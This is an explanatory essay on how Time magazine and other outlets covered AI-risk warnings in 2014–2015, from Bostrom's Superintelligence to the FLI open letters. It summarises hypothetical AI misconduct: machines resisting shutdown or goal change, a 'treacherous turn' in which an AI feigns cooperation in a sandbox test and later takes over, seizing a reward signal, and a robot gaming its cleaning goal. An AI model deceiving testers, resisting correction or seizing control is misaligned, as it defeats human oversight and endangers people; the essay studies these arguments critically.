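# Time magazine's coverage of warnings about AI risk, 2014–2015

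## Bostrom's Superintelligence and the state of the debate in mid-2014

Between July 2014 and July 2015, the idea that artificial intelligence (AI) could endanger humanity moved from a small circle of philosophers and technologists into general news. It spread through a book by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, remarks by the entrepreneur Elon Musk and the physicist Stephen Hawking, and two open letters. The American news magazine Time was among the outlets that reported the warnings, as were The Times of London and The New York Times, which are separate publications. Time was founded in 1923, and in 2014 it came out weekly in print and also published online at time.com. Other outlets sometimes reran its online items, as Fortune did in October 2014 with Dan Kedmey (2014), *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like ‘summoning the demon’*.

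The AI of 2014 was narrow. Programs could beat the best humans at chess, and IBM's Watson had beaten two champions of the television quiz *Jeopardy!*, but Bostrom (2014) said in a September interview, *Nick Bostrom on artificial intelligence*, that such systems lacked general intelligence. Apple's assistant Siri could follow simple spoken commands, machine translation was usable but imperfect, and no one had managed to program common sense. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) rated the best programs for the board game Go as very strong amateurs and guessed that they might beat the human world champion in about a decade. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's leading players, in March 2016.

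A few terms recur in the debate. A superintelligence is an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually every field. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. In an intelligence explosion, an AI improves its own design, becomes better at improving it, and so quickly passes human ability. The mathematician I. J. Good described this process in 1965 and called the first such machine the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. "Singularity" is a popular name for the point at which machines outsmart humans, and Time used it in 2014. Bostrom avoided the word because writers had used it in too many senses and it had acquired an "unholy (yet almost millenarian) aura".

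### The Transcendence column

Stephen Hawking had raised the alarm before the book came out. On 1 May 2014 the British newspaper The Independent published *Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence*, a column he wrote with the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek. The occasion was *Transcendence*, a Hollywood film about highly intelligent machines that was then in cinemas. The four wrote that armed forces were already considering weapons that choose and eliminate their own targets, and that in the medium term AI might bring both great wealth and great dislocation. Further off, they saw no physical law against a machine that computes better than a human brain, and such a machine might set off the intelligence explosion Good had described. They argued that AI's impact depends in the short term on who controls it and in the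 long term on whether it can be controlled at all.

The four then made the comparison that people remembered. If a superior alien civilisation sent word that it would arrive in a few decades, they wrote, humanity would hardly just reply "OK, call us when you get here" and leave the lights on, yet this was more or less what was happening with AI. They saw little serious research outside a handful of non-profit institutes, including Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford and the Future of Life Institute. Tegmark had just helped to found the latter, which later issued both open letters of 2015.

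The alien comparison is fair as a complaint about neglect, since an event of that size would deserve some preparation even if it were unlikely. But accepting the comparison means assuming much of what was in dispute. The aliens in the story exist and have announced roughly when they will land, whereas nobody in 2014 knew when a machine would match human ability, or whether one would. The aliens also have their own purposes, while engineers would have at least some say in a machine's purposes. Bostrom's book is mainly about how much say they would have.

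### The argument of the book

*Superintelligence* came out in Britain in July 2014 and in the United States in September (Chen, 2014, *Is Artificial Intelligence a Threat?*). Bostrom's stock example is a machine whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, and each step of his argument applies to it.

Bostrom considers several routes to superintelligence without committing to one: software designed as AI from the start, fast computer emulations of human brains, and the genetic enhancement of people. In *Is Artificial Intelligence Really an Existential Threat to Humanity?*, Edward Geist (2015), a critic of the book, found him "surprisingly agnostic" about the form that a superintelligence would take. Bostrom is confident only that machines will eventually far surpass biological intelligence.

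If engineers built a paperclip machine about as capable as they are, it could design software too, and so could make itself smarter in order to make more clips. In Chen's retelling, the machine starts by collecting clips, works out that it could get more if it were smarter, and begins improving its own algorithm. In the fastest of the book's scenarios, the climb from human level to something far beyond it takes minutes, hours or days, which would leave nobody else time to catch up. The first superintelligence might then hold what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage and use it to form a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-maker at the top.

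In *AI Could Doom The Human Race Within A Century, Oxford Professor Says*, an August 2014 interview with Kathleen Miles, Bostrom also described a scenario in which AI advances more slowly. Many systems of similar ability would compete, and their owners would copy digital minds by the minute. Wages would fall below what humans need to survive. He thought most humans would probably die out in this case too, unless social structures held and some people could live on returns from capital.

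Bostrom argues that a superintelligent machine could still devote itself to making paperclips, because an agent with more or less any level of intelligence could have more or less any final goal. He calls this the orthogonality thesis, and had set it out two years before the book in *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012). By intelligence he means only skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, of a man who cares about his future pain unless it will fall on a Tuesday. Such a man may be irrational, but he could still plan superbly. The thesis concerns what is possible in principle and does not predict which goals engineers will install. Bostrom also grants exceptions, since a very dim system could not hold very complicated goals. He adds that a simple goal, such as counting grains of sand, would be easier to build into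 a machine than anything like human values.

Very different final goals lead to some of the same intermediate goals, a pattern Bostrom calls instrumental convergence. A machine whose goal is to make paperclips next year has reason to still exist next year, whether or not it values its own survival. It also has reason to acquire matter and energy, and to stop anyone from changing its goal, since it would make fewer clips with a different one. Such a machine could be a danger to people without any malice toward them. When Miles asked Bostrom what this means for people, he answered that humans might switch the machine off and that their bodies contain atoms that could become clips.

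Miles then proposed a limit of a hundred clips a day for ten days. Bostrom replied that the machine would now maximise the probability of having made exactly that number, and might keep counting them with an apparatus the size of a planet. The reply presupposes a machine that keeps maximising as long as any gain remains, however tiny, and much of the argument's force depends on that assumption.

In *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, a passage reprinted on its own, Bostrom argues that a dangerous AI could pass careful testing. He imagines years in which smarter systems prove safer, with cars crashing less and military robots killing fewer bystanders. Researchers then run a more general AI in a sandbox, a sealed-off environment, see only cooperation, and release it. A paperclip-making AI would pass this test because, while it is weak, obeying is the surest way to make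 more paperclips later. Once nobody can stop it, it gains nothing by obeying. Bostrom calls the switch from obedience a treacherous turn. The AI need not have planned it from the beginning. An AI with the goal of making its sponsor happy might be helpful and charming for years, until it is clever enough to work out that electrodes in the sponsor's brain would achieve that goal more reliably.

This step is the most troubling and the hardest to test. If a dangerous machine and a safe one behave alike until the end, engineers cannot tell which one they have built, however long it behaves well, and it is hard to say what observation would count against the theory.

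The second half of the book covers the control problem. Bostrom regards limits on a machine's capabilities as a stopgap at best and puts his hope in giving it the right final goal before the intelligence explosion. He told Miles that such a goal is hard to state in English, let alone in computer code. He also would not want to fix today's values for all time, since earlier ages had moral blind spots that are now plain. By his count, "maybe six people" were working full time on the problem.

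### What the surveyed experts expected

None of these steps gives a date. For that, Bostrom drew on a poll he had run with the philosopher Vincent Müller in 2012 and 2013. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) describes the poll in full. Müller and Bostrom wrote to four groups: participants in a 2011 conference on the philosophy and theory of AI (PT-AI), participants in two Oxford conferences on artificial general intelligence (AGI), members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence (EETN), and the hundred most cited living authors in the field (TOP100). Of the 549 people they contacted, 170 answered. The main question was when "high-level machine intelligence" would exist, which they defined as a machine able to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human.

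| Group | Invited | Answered | Median year for a 50% chance | Average probability: "on balance bad" | Average probability: "existential catastrophe" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PT-AI | 88 | 43 | 2048 | 17% | 18% |
| AGI | 111 | 72 | 2040 | 12% | 24% |
| EETN | 250 | 26 | 2050 | 13% | 6% |
| TOP100 | 100 | 29 | 2050 | 13% | 8% |
| All | 549 | 170 | 2040 | 13% | 18% |

Across all groups, the median respondent gave a 10% chance by 2022 and a 90% chance by 2075. These figures exclude anyone who ticked "never", as one in six did for the 90% mark. The median respondent gave a 75% chance that superintelligence would follow within thirty years of such a machine, though the most cited authors put it at 50%.

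Müller and Bostrom asked each person to divide 100% among five outcomes and then averaged the answers. The 18% is therefore the average probability that respondents gave to catastrophe, not the share of experts who expected one, which the table omits. The two bad outcomes together come to 31% for the whole sample and 21% for the most cited authors.

The sample is a weak measure of what AI researchers thought. Two thirds of the answers came from people who had attended conferences that Müller or Bostrom organised or hosted, and the AGI group alone, whose members had committed themselves to building general AI, supplied 42%. Only 29 of the hundred most cited authors replied. Some people declined on principle, including the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a veteran critic of AI, who refused to answer "such a biased questionnaire". Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 non-respondents and found no sign that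 they expected later dates, but only three of them answered, which is too few to prove much. However, 107 of the respondents gave computer science as their main discipline, so the worry was not confined to philosophers. The poll supports the modest claim that a fair number of informed people thought human-level AI possible by mid-century and saw a real chance of a terrible outcome.

Bostrom warned readers against drawing strong conclusions from the survey and thought that its median dates gave too little probability to human-level AI arriving late. His argument does not depend on an early date. Luke Muehlhauser, who ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, made this point in the World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence*. He wrote that he and Bostrom both expected human-level AI later than most AI scientists did, but wanted research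 to start at once because the safety work might take decades.

### Geist's objection

Khatchadourian (2015) observed in *The Doomsday Invention*, a New Yorker profile of Bostrom, that people who called AI harmless tended to work in AI. One of the more detailed technical objections, however, came from Geist, a historian who held a fellowship in nuclear security at Stanford. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists published his article on 30 July 2015.

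Geist accepts that human-level AI is possible but argues from the history of AI research against a sudden leap beyond it. In the late 1950s Herbert Simon and Allen Newell wrote the General Problem Solver, a program that could in principle solve any fully specified symbolic problem, and they tried to make it improve itself. It did badly on practical problems. By the 1970s researchers had concluded that the power of such programs depended on the knowledge they contained and hardly at all on how cleverly they drew inferences. In the next decade, mathematical analysis showed that even simple schemes for storing knowledge can, in the worst case, need exponential time to answer a query. Geist concludes that a machine could not make itself superintelligent by refining its algorithms, and that it would run into trouble if it simply accumulated facts.

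Bostrom can answer a good part of this. His first chapter describes the same exponential barrier and treats AI as a search for shortcuts around it. Human brains face the same worst cases and get by on rules of thumb, so a machine would need only better rules of thumb to surpass them, and no theorem about worst cases rules that out. Geist's argument about speed is stronger. New technology comes from long rounds of trial and failure, many of them in the physical world, and nothing in the logic of the intelligence explosion shows that a machine could skip them. A rise over years is easier to defend than a rise overnight, and it would give people more time to react.

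Geist's other objection is that any machine that keeps inventing new concepts risks changing the meaning of its goals, so a friendly goal would not stay friendly. He infers this from Douglas Lenat's program EURISKO, which could rewrite its own concepts and rules. EURISKO won the American championship of a futuristic naval war game in 1981 and 1982, though Lenat had to weed out its many useless ideas and gave himself 60% of the credit. He eventually restricted its ability to modify itself because it needed constant supervision to keep it from damaging its own control structure. Bostrom allows that an agent may sometimes have reason to alter its final goals, but he treats these cases as exceptions.

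Geist expects the drift to be towards some machine equivalent of the urge to survive and reproduce, which is close to the behaviour that Bostrom fears. If he is right, his objection weakens Bostrom's remedy more than Bostrom's diagnosis of the danger. Geist wanted policymakers to worry about cruder systems, such as the submarine-hunting drones that the Pentagon's research agency was developing.

### Musk's tweets

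On 3 August 2014, a few weeks after the book went on sale in Britain, Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, tweeted that it was worth reading and that people needed to be "super careful" with AI, which was "potentially more dangerous than nukes". In a second tweet that day, he hoped that humans were "not just the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence", but added that this was "increasingly probable". A boot loader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system. *Elon Musk Says Robots Could Be More Dangerous Than Nukes*, by Adam Pasick, reproduced both tweets.

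The Christian Science Monitor reported the next day, in *Elon Musk*, that Twitter users had shared or favourited the first tweet thousands of times. ABC News also covered it, and Newcomb's (2014) *What Elon Musk Says Could Be More Dangerous Than Nuclear Weapons* gave 1 September as the book's American publication date. Americans could therefore read the comparison with nuclear weapons four weeks before the book behind it reached their shops. Some reporters explained the reasoning in the meantime. Pasick described how machines could pursue harmless-sounding goals to ruinous ends, and quoted Bostrom and his colleagues. The tweets contained a verdict but no reasons, which made the warning easy to repeat.

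Searches found no Time piece on the book from July to September 2014. The magazine published a one-paragraph summary of it later that year.

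## Musk, Hawking and Kurzweil in Time, October to December 2014

On 24 October 2014 Elon Musk spoke at a symposium marking the centenary of the aeronautics and astronautics department at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). He talked mostly about SpaceX, but about an hour in, an audience member asked him about AI. Three days later Time ran a short item on his answer. In December it published a list of five people who feared AI, and then an essay in which the inventor Ray Kurzweil told readers not to fear it. All three pieces ran at time.com, and no print version of any of them is known.

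### Musk at MIT

Silicon Republic, an Irish technology site, printed the answer at length. Musk said that if he had to guess at the biggest existential threat, it was "probably" AI. He was "increasingly inclined" to favour "some regulatory oversight", perhaps both national and international, to keep people from doing something very foolish. In the comparison that made headlines, he said that with AI "we're summoning the demon", like the man in the stories who is sure he can control it with his pentagram and holy water. The questioner joked that no HAL 9000, the murderous computer of *2001: A Space Odyssey*, would be going to Mars. Musk replied that HAL was a puppy dog compared with the AI he had in mind.

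Kedmey covered Musk's remarks in four short paragraphs and credited The Washington Post. Kedmey quoted Musk's words about the demon and the pentagram but dropped most of his hedging. The item said that AI "could pose" the biggest existential threat, which is cautious wording, but Musk's doubt was about how AI ranks among the dangers, and readers would not know that he had been guessing. Kedmey also wrote that Musk had called for an international regulatory framework, when Musk had only leaned towards some oversight.

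Other outlets did the same or worse. The Christian Science Monitor's *Will the machines take over?* reported Musk as saying that governments need to begin regulating AI. Seth Weintraub (2014), on the site Electrek, apparently misheard the sentence and transcribed it as a statement that scientists increasingly wanted oversight.

The demon comparison contains part of an argument. The summoner's mistake is his confidence that he can control the demon, and control is also the central problem of Bostrom's book. But Bostrom's paperclip machine, unlike a demon, is dangerous without malice, and Musk did not explain at MIT why control would fail, though he had done so two weeks earlier. Geier (2014), in *Elon Musk says your spam filter might kill you*, reported for Fortune that Musk worried about a machine that keeps improving itself and whose utility function, the measure of success it maximises,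 is bad for humanity. His example was a spam filter that determines that the best way to get rid of spam is to get rid of people. Kedmey's item had room for one sentence of this kind, which would have explained what the demon stood for.

### Hawking's answer to the BBC

Stephen Hawking had motor neurone disease and spoke through a computer. On 2 December 2014 he was in London to present a new version of its software, which Intel had built with help from the British company Swiftkey. The software learned how he wrote and suggested the words he might want next. The BBC's technology correspondent, Rory Cellan-Jones, interviewed Hawking about it. Cellan-Jones explained in the BBC's *Does AI really threaten the future of the human race?* (2014) that he asked about AI because Swiftkey had worked on the software.

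Ingham and Mollard (2014), in *Artificial intelligence*, a report for the news agency AFP, quoted Hawking as saying that the primitive forms of AI already in existence "have proved very useful", but that full AI "could spell the end of the human race". He said such a machine would take off on its own and redesign itself ever faster, and that humans, held back by slow biological evolution, could not compete. This is I. J. Good's intelligence explosion. Hawking did not explain in this answer what goals the machine would have or why people would come to harm.

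The BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind* (2014) included Hawking's remark about useful AI and a dissenting view from Rollo Carpenter, who created the conversation program Cleverbot. Carpenter believed that people would stay in charge of the technology for "a decently long time" and that it would help solve many of the world's problems. But his disagreement with Hawking was narrow. He expected full AI within the next few decades and, though he was optimistic, granted that nobody could know whether it would help people, ignore them or destroy them.

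### Time's list of five

The interview prompted Time to publish *5 Very Smart People Who Think Artificial Intelligence Could Bring the Apocalypse* (2014). The list opened with "super-smart killer robots". Time wrote that a growing number of AI experts expected machines to eventually outthink humans, at a moment called the singularity. After that, robots might do the work while people relaxed, or AI might exterminate any creature it saw as a competitor for control of the Earth. The entries covered Hawking, Musk, Bostrom, the documentary maker James Barrat and the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge.

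Time quoted Hawking's warning to the BBC but left out the sentence before it, about useful AI. Associated Press' *Hawking* (2014) kept that remark in a report of only a few sentences, so lack of space does not explain the cut. Time also wrote that Hawking had long considered extermination the more likely of the two outcomes. Neither of the sources it quoted supports this. He told the BBC what full AI "could" do, and the May column on *Transcendence* called AI potentially the best or the worst thing ever to happen to humanity, without saying which was more probable. The BBC reported that he repeated the column's wording almost exactly at a Cambridge event two years later and added, "We do not yet know which."

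The list quoted the column's comparison with an alien landing as Hawking's alone. This left out his co-author Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher who had helped to write the field's standard textbook, as HuffPost later pointed out. Russell's name would have helped to answer readers who might reasonably wonder what a physicist knew about computing. The Independent's *Stephen Hawking* (2014), reporting the same BBC interview, mentioned that he had written the column with a group of scientists. Crediting Hawking alone was common, however, and it was effective. According to The Week's *Why top scientists are so worried about intelligent machines*, the column got everyone's attention when CNBC ran it under a headline with Hawking's name.

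Musk's entry repeated his remarks about the demon and the existential threat, and his tweet about nuclear weapons. His earlier inclination towards some oversight had become a call for national or international regulations. Time also described him as "no fan of AI". In March he had joined Mark Zuckerberg and the actor Ashton Kutcher in investing $40 million in Vicarious, a company trying to build an artificial brain. Live Science had reported the investment in its story on the MIT remark, along with Musk's explanation that he wanted to keep an eye on the technology.

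Bostrom's entry was the one-paragraph summary of *Superintelligence* that Time's readers got in 2014. It said that machines cleverer than people could decide to wipe out humanity very quickly, using unseen pathogens, human recruits or brute force. These methods belong to a takeover scenario in the book's sixth chapter. Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 8* (2014), a guide for an online reading group, divides the scenario into stages in which an AI improves itself, makes a long-term plan while pretending to be nice, and then acts openly, perhaps starting by killing the humans to remove opposition. In the book, the killing serves some other goal. Time left that goal out, so readers would probably have guessed that the machine acted from hatred or ambition, though Bostrom's argument doesn't depend on either motive.

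The entry closed with Bostrom's line about a society of technological marvels with nobody there to enjoy them, "a Disneyland without children". Time presented this as the world after machines had eradicated people, but in Bostrom's book the line describes a different scenario, which doesn't require any machine to decide to kill anyone. Billions or trillions of digital minds compete so hard that they lose whatever doesn't help them compete, and Bostrom worries that this might include consciousness. The result could be an economy full of brilliant activity in which nothing feels anything. Scott Alexander's blog post *Growing Children For Bostrom's Disneyland* (2014) quotes the whole passage.

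The list's entry on Barrat, author of *Our Final Invention*, a 2013 book that Time called new, came closest to giving a reason to expect harm. He argued that a goal-seeking machine will gather resources and so compete with humans, even if its makers built it only to play chess. This is roughly Bostrom's instrumental convergence, but Time's paraphrase blurred it in two places. It called the drive for resources innate, whereas on Bostrom's account a machine seeks resources because they are useful for almost any goal. It also suggested that a clever enough chess machine "might get other ideas", when the worry is that the machine would pursue its original goal without limit. Time also quoted Barrat's own, better wording, that such a system would go to ridiculous lengths "without meticulous, countervailing instructions", which implies that the right instructions might prevent it.

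Vinge, who Time said probably coined "the singularity", wrote in a 1993 essay that every advance in automation brings so large an economic, military or even artistic advantage that a ban only ensures that someone else gets there first. If he was right, the rules Musk was leaning towards would fail, or at least have to bind every serious competitor at once. Time included both men in the same short list but did not mention the conflict. Vinge was restrained about extinction, calling it "one possibility".

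The list showed that well-known and able people were worried, which was true and was news to many readers. But because Time had selected the five for being worried, the list could not show how common the worry was among people who knew the subject. A writer for the economics site Econlib later observed that journalists can compile a long list of very smart people who fear AI and another of very smart people who do not. He took this to mean that nobody knows who is right, which he found alarming in itself. None of the five was a working AI researcher, though Time could have found some who were worried. Scott Alexander, in *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, collected examples such as David McAllester, a Chicago professor who thought it inevitable that machines would design smarter versions of themselves and called the prospect "incredibly dangerous".

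### The experts disagree

Ingham and Mollard interviewed six specialists that week and found them divided. Daniela Cerqui, an anthropologist at Lausanne, was pleased that someone from the hard sciences had said what she had been saying for years. Bostrom told them that the threat was not immediate, and that drones, driverless cars and factory robots were still clearly under human control. But he expected machines to surpass biological intelligence eventually, with "significant existential risks".

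Much of the scepticism was about dates. Tony Cohn, a professor of automated reasoning at Leeds, said that full AI would not come in his lifetime because robots did badly in messy surroundings and lacked common sense. The AFP report also quoted from a book by Stuart Armstrong of Oxford on the long record of failed predictions that AI was fifteen to twenty-five years away. Armstrong, a colleague of Bostrom's, still took the danger seriously, and the two views are compatible. Hawking had given no date, so slow progress did not refute his warning.

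Jean-Gabriel Ganascia, an AI expert and philosopher in Paris, challenged Hawking's claim itself, saying that Hawking had no evidence that technology would develop separately from humans. He was correct, since nobody had observed a machine that did so. The case for worry rests on reasoning about what a capable goal-seeking system would do, so someone who wants data before worrying will find it weak. Bostrom would answer that the data might arrive too late to be useful.

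Bostrom had already made arguments against two other replies. Allan Tucker, a computer scientist at Brunel University, thought that machines lacked the motive to survive, which people have from evolution and which engineers would find very hard to build in. On Bostrom's view they would not have to, since a machine with almost any goal has reason to keep running. Charlie Ortiz, who led AI work at the software company Nuance, told Live Science that the fears were "way overblown" and that people become kinder as they become more intelligent. Even if that is true of people, it does not apply to a machine whose goals someone else has chosen unless intelligence by itself brings good values, which Bostrom rejected in his orthogonality thesis.

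Mark Bishop's *Fear artificial stupidity, not artificial intelligence* (2014) went further than any of these and argued that computers would never match the human mind. Bishop's reasons were that computers manipulate symbols without understanding them, as the philosopher John Searle had argued, that they cannot be conscious unless teacups are conscious too, and that they lack mathematical insight, which the physicist Roger Penrose held that no computation could produce. The first two reasons do little to rebut Bostrom, since a machine could predict and plan well without understanding or consciousness. Penrose's claim would set a real limit on what machines can do, but a system that lacked human insight into proofs might still be better than humans at strategy or persuasion. Bishop did think that AI could threaten humanity, through crude autonomous weapons that escalate a conflict when they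 face each other.

The Conversation's *Is Stephen Hawking right?* (2014) cited support for Hawking from Ray Solomonoff, one of AI's pioneers. Solomonoff wrote in 1967 that very intelligent machines were not in prospect, but that the dangers were serious enough to deserve a lot of thought beforehand. He expected a sudden change, from no experience of serious machine intelligence to a very intelligent machine in perhaps a month.

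### Kurzweil's reply in Time

Kurzweil was a director of engineering at Google and the best-known enthusiast for the singularity, which he expected around 2045. His author page on Time's site, *Ray Kurzweil*, dates his essay *Don't Fear Artificial Intelligence* to 19 December 2014 and lists it under Ideas. The subheading presented the essay as a guide to making AI safe after "two great thinkers", Hawking and Musk, had seen danger in it. Kurzweil was therefore answering two short warnings, and he did not reply directly to Bostrom's reasoning, which Time had not laid out.

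Kurzweil began by saying that humanity had lived with existential risk since the nuclear drills of his 1950s childhood, and later with the possibility that a terrorist might engineer a virus. His main precedent for AI was biotechnology. In 1975 scientists met at Asilomar in California to consider the dangers of recombinant DNA, the splicing of genes from different organisms, and drew up guidelines. Kurzweil wrote that there had been no significant problem, accidental or deliberate, in the 39 years since. He thought AI could follow the same course, and noted that universities and companies were already working on safety guidelines.

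Asilomar is a good precedent for researchers seeing a danger early and agreeing on precautions, but a weaker one for those precautions being enough. Bacteria don't fake good behavior to get out of a laboratory, so biologists can learn something about their methods from a long record without accidents. In Bostrom's treacherous turn, a machine would produce the same clean record while it was weak, whatever it meant to do later. Biologists could also revise their rules as they learned, but Bostrom's view of AI was that "we will only get one chance," as quoted in Business Insider's *2029*, which set Kurzweil's essay beside Bostrom's book.

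That view depends on how fast AI improves. If AI becomes very powerful over many years, with visible failures along the way, engineers can correct their methods much as biologists did, and Kurzweil's comparison holds up fairly well, but it does not if the change takes days. Kurzweil's second argument was that films show one or two groups fighting over "the AI", while in reality it was already in a billion or two billion hands through smartphones. But having access to a system is different from controlling it, and wide access to today's AI does not show that no single project could pull ahead later. *Taking superintelligence seriously* (Brundage, 2015) quotes the economist Robin Hanson, who gave a better reason to doubt that one could. Hanson argued that intelligence is a name for being good at many mental tasks with many separate tools, and that there is no one place to improve it. He therefore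 could not see how one project could improve vastly faster than the rest of the world.

The specific safeguards were the least developed part of the essay. Kurzweil proposed clearly defining each AI program's mission and building in encrypted protections against unauthorised use. Encryption might keep a thief or a terrorist from taking over a system, but neither safeguard addresses the paperclip machine, which works for its rightful owner and has a clear mission. Kurzweil did not discuss how to write a mission that stays harmless when a very capable machine carries it out literally.

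Kurzweil also argued that there was time to work out ethical standards, whether human-level AI was several decades off, as most people in the field thought, or would arrive in 2029, as he expected. His own forecast makes this less comforting, because it allowed fifteen years for a problem that might take decades. He cited Steven Pinker's finding that violence had fallen steeply over the centuries and concluded that better governance was the best protection. This is a sensible answer to the fear that people will misuse AI against each other, but even a peaceful and well-governed society could mistakenly build machines that pursue goals nobody intended.

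Still, Kurzweil gave Time's readers an argument they could examine, which neither the October item nor most of the December list had done. He was also less dismissive than his headline. He wrote of a duty to realise AI's promise while controlling its peril and, like Bostrom, wanted safety standards in place before the machines arrived.

### Brundage and Bostrom on the coverage

Miles Brundage, then at Arizona State University, complained in his review of *Superintelligence* that mischaracterisations of Bostrom and his endorsers "abound in the media". He meant opinion pieces that claimed to refute people like Musk by listing what current AI could not do. He wrote that these missed the point because keeping highly intelligent systems safe might be so hard that research should start decades ahead. His complaint also applies to Cohn's reply, at least as an answer to Bostrom. Time's list had a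 different fault, because it repeated the warnings but left out most of the reasoning behind them.

Brundage admired Bostrom's book but had reservations. He thought Bostrom had refuted the idea that the risks could be ignored, but had not settled whether a single AI project could take over the world. Besides Hanson, he cited Grace, who found surprisingly little evidence that spending more on a technology reliably speeds it up. That counts against the theory that a machine would improve ever faster as it put more effort into its own design. He also quoted the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who suspected that growing complexity might halt machines' progress, perhaps for the same reason that whales and elephants don't outthink humans despite their bigger brains. He found the book short on concrete policy too.

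In *A Difficult Topic* (2015), a short essay for the website Edge, Bostrom complained that people tend to turn any complex new idea into "a familiar cliché", and that for some bizarre reason they bring up science fiction whenever the future of machine intelligence is discussed. The reporting of late 2014 supports his complaint. Geier opened with HAL, Skynet and *The Matrix*, Ingham and Mollard opened with HAL and the Terminator, and the BBC illustrated its second article with a picture of Arnold Schwarzenegger. Journalists were not solely responsible, since Hawking and his co-authors had used a Hollywood film as the occasion for their column, and Musk had mentioned demons before anyone in the audience mentioned HAL.

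Bostrom then set out a mild position. He thought machines were still very bad at thinking except in narrow domains. They would probably overtake humans one day, but the date was so uncertain that predictions should allow for a wide range. He thought the outcome could be the best or the worst thing in history, and that the most useful step was to draw talented mathematicians and computer scientists into research on controlling such machines. He allowed that the problem might have an easy solution, or that things might go well without any special effort. Time's paragraph on him mentioned neither the research nor the chance that it would prove unnecessary.

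## The two open letters of 2015

In January 2015 many of AI's leading researchers signed an open letter asking for more work on making AI reliable and beneficial, which was close to what Bostrom had been recommending. In July many of the same people signed another letter, asking for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) organised both. The worry in January was about AI systems that fail to do what people want, and in July it was about weapons that would kill as their owners intended. A casual reader could mistake the second letter for a repeat of the first, because Musk, Hawking and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak signed both and reporters tended to lead with famous names.

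### Puerto Rico and the January letter

In early January FLI held a conference in Puerto Rico called "The Future of AI: Opportunities and Challenges". Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute helped to organise it (Future of Humanity Institute, 2015), and Musk took part. Stuart Russell, Max Tegmark and Daniel Dewey, a researcher at Bostrom's institute, drafted a list of research questions with input from the participants. On 11 January FLI published a four-paragraph open letter with the list attached.

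The Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) describes steady progress in AI. Even small improvements had become worth large sums, which drew in more investment, so the signatories expected AI's effect on society to grow. They thought the benefits could be huge, because everything that civilisation offers comes from human intelligence, which AI could magnify. But they said the field had mostly worked on techniques without regard to their purpose. They recommended more research on making AI "robust and beneficial", and explained this as "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". Their strongest word for what could go wrong was "pitfalls". They did not mention extinction or superintelligence, and they did not ask for regulation.

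The request was mild enough to attract people who disagreed about much else. The signatories included all three founders of DeepMind (Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman), Facebook's AI chief Yann LeCun, Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto and Google, and Peter Norvig, who had written the field's standard textbook with Russell. Tom Dietterich, the president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), also signed, as did Yoshua Bengio, one of the doubters Brundage had quoted. Signing therefore did not commit anyone to Bostrom's forecast. At least four of the five people on Time's December list, which had included no working AI researchers, signed as well.

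CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), a notice from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, listed over 70 signatories on the first day. The Register's *Hawking and friends* (2015) reported more than 150 a day later. Nearly 7,000 people had signed by the time AI Magazine printed the letter in its winter issue as *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015). The Future of Life Institute's page now shows 11,251 signatures. The early names are better evidence of expert opinion than the later totals, because filmmakers, students and health-care workers had signed by the time AI Magazine went to press.

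### The research agenda

*Research priorities for robust and beneficial artificial intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2015), in a version dated 23 January, divides the agenda into a near-term part, which includes questions of economics and law, and a long-term part. One economic question is which jobs machines will take over, and in what order. On law, Russell, Dewey and Tegmark imagined self-driving cars that halve America's roughly 40,000 annual road deaths and bring their makers 20,000 lawsuits instead of 20,000 thank-you notes. They asked what legal framework would let society benefit from the safer cars.

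Four kinds of computer science research appear in both parts.

| Kind of research | Question | Near-term example | Long-term example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Does the system meet its formal requirements? | seL4, the core of an operating system, which its makers checked mathematically | Systems that rewrite themselves many times |
| Validity | Are those the right requirements? | A robot vacuum cleaner with a badly worded task | Human values that nobody can fully write down |
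| Security | Can outsiders manipulate the system? | Software flaws such as the Heartbleed bug | "Containers" for AI that might do harm outside them |
| Control | Can people correct the system once it is running? | Handing control from a self-driving car to its driver | Systems that do not resist being switched off |

The vacuum cleaner example shows how a system can pass verification and still behave badly. A proof about a system has the form "if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then the behaviour satisfies requirements ψ". Even if the proof is sound, φ may be false in the real world, or ψ may be the wrong requirement. A robot whose task is to clean up as much dirt as possible, and which can empty its container onto the floor, will satisfy ψ by dumping the same dirt and cleaning it up repeatedly. The designer should have asked for a clean floor, but no proof would have revealed the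 mistake, because "beneficial" has no formal definition against which to check ψ. Bostrom's paperclip machine has the same fault, but the vacuum cleaner shows that the fault can occur without superintelligence.

AI Magazine also published a revised agenda, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016). Its long-term part is closer to Bostrom's book. A machine that rewrites itself would ideally prove that each new version is safe before running it. But Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems show that a consistent formal system of sufficient power cannot prove its own consistency, so a machine cannot, in the obvious way, certify a successor that reasons as it does. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark did not know whether researchers could solve this problem.

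On validity, "Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" said that turning even a literal reading of a body of law into a utility function was far beyond abilities at the time. Rewarding a machine for good behaviour is also risky, because a capable enough machine may try to take control of the reward signal. One alternative the paper suggested is inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system infers what people want by observing what they do.

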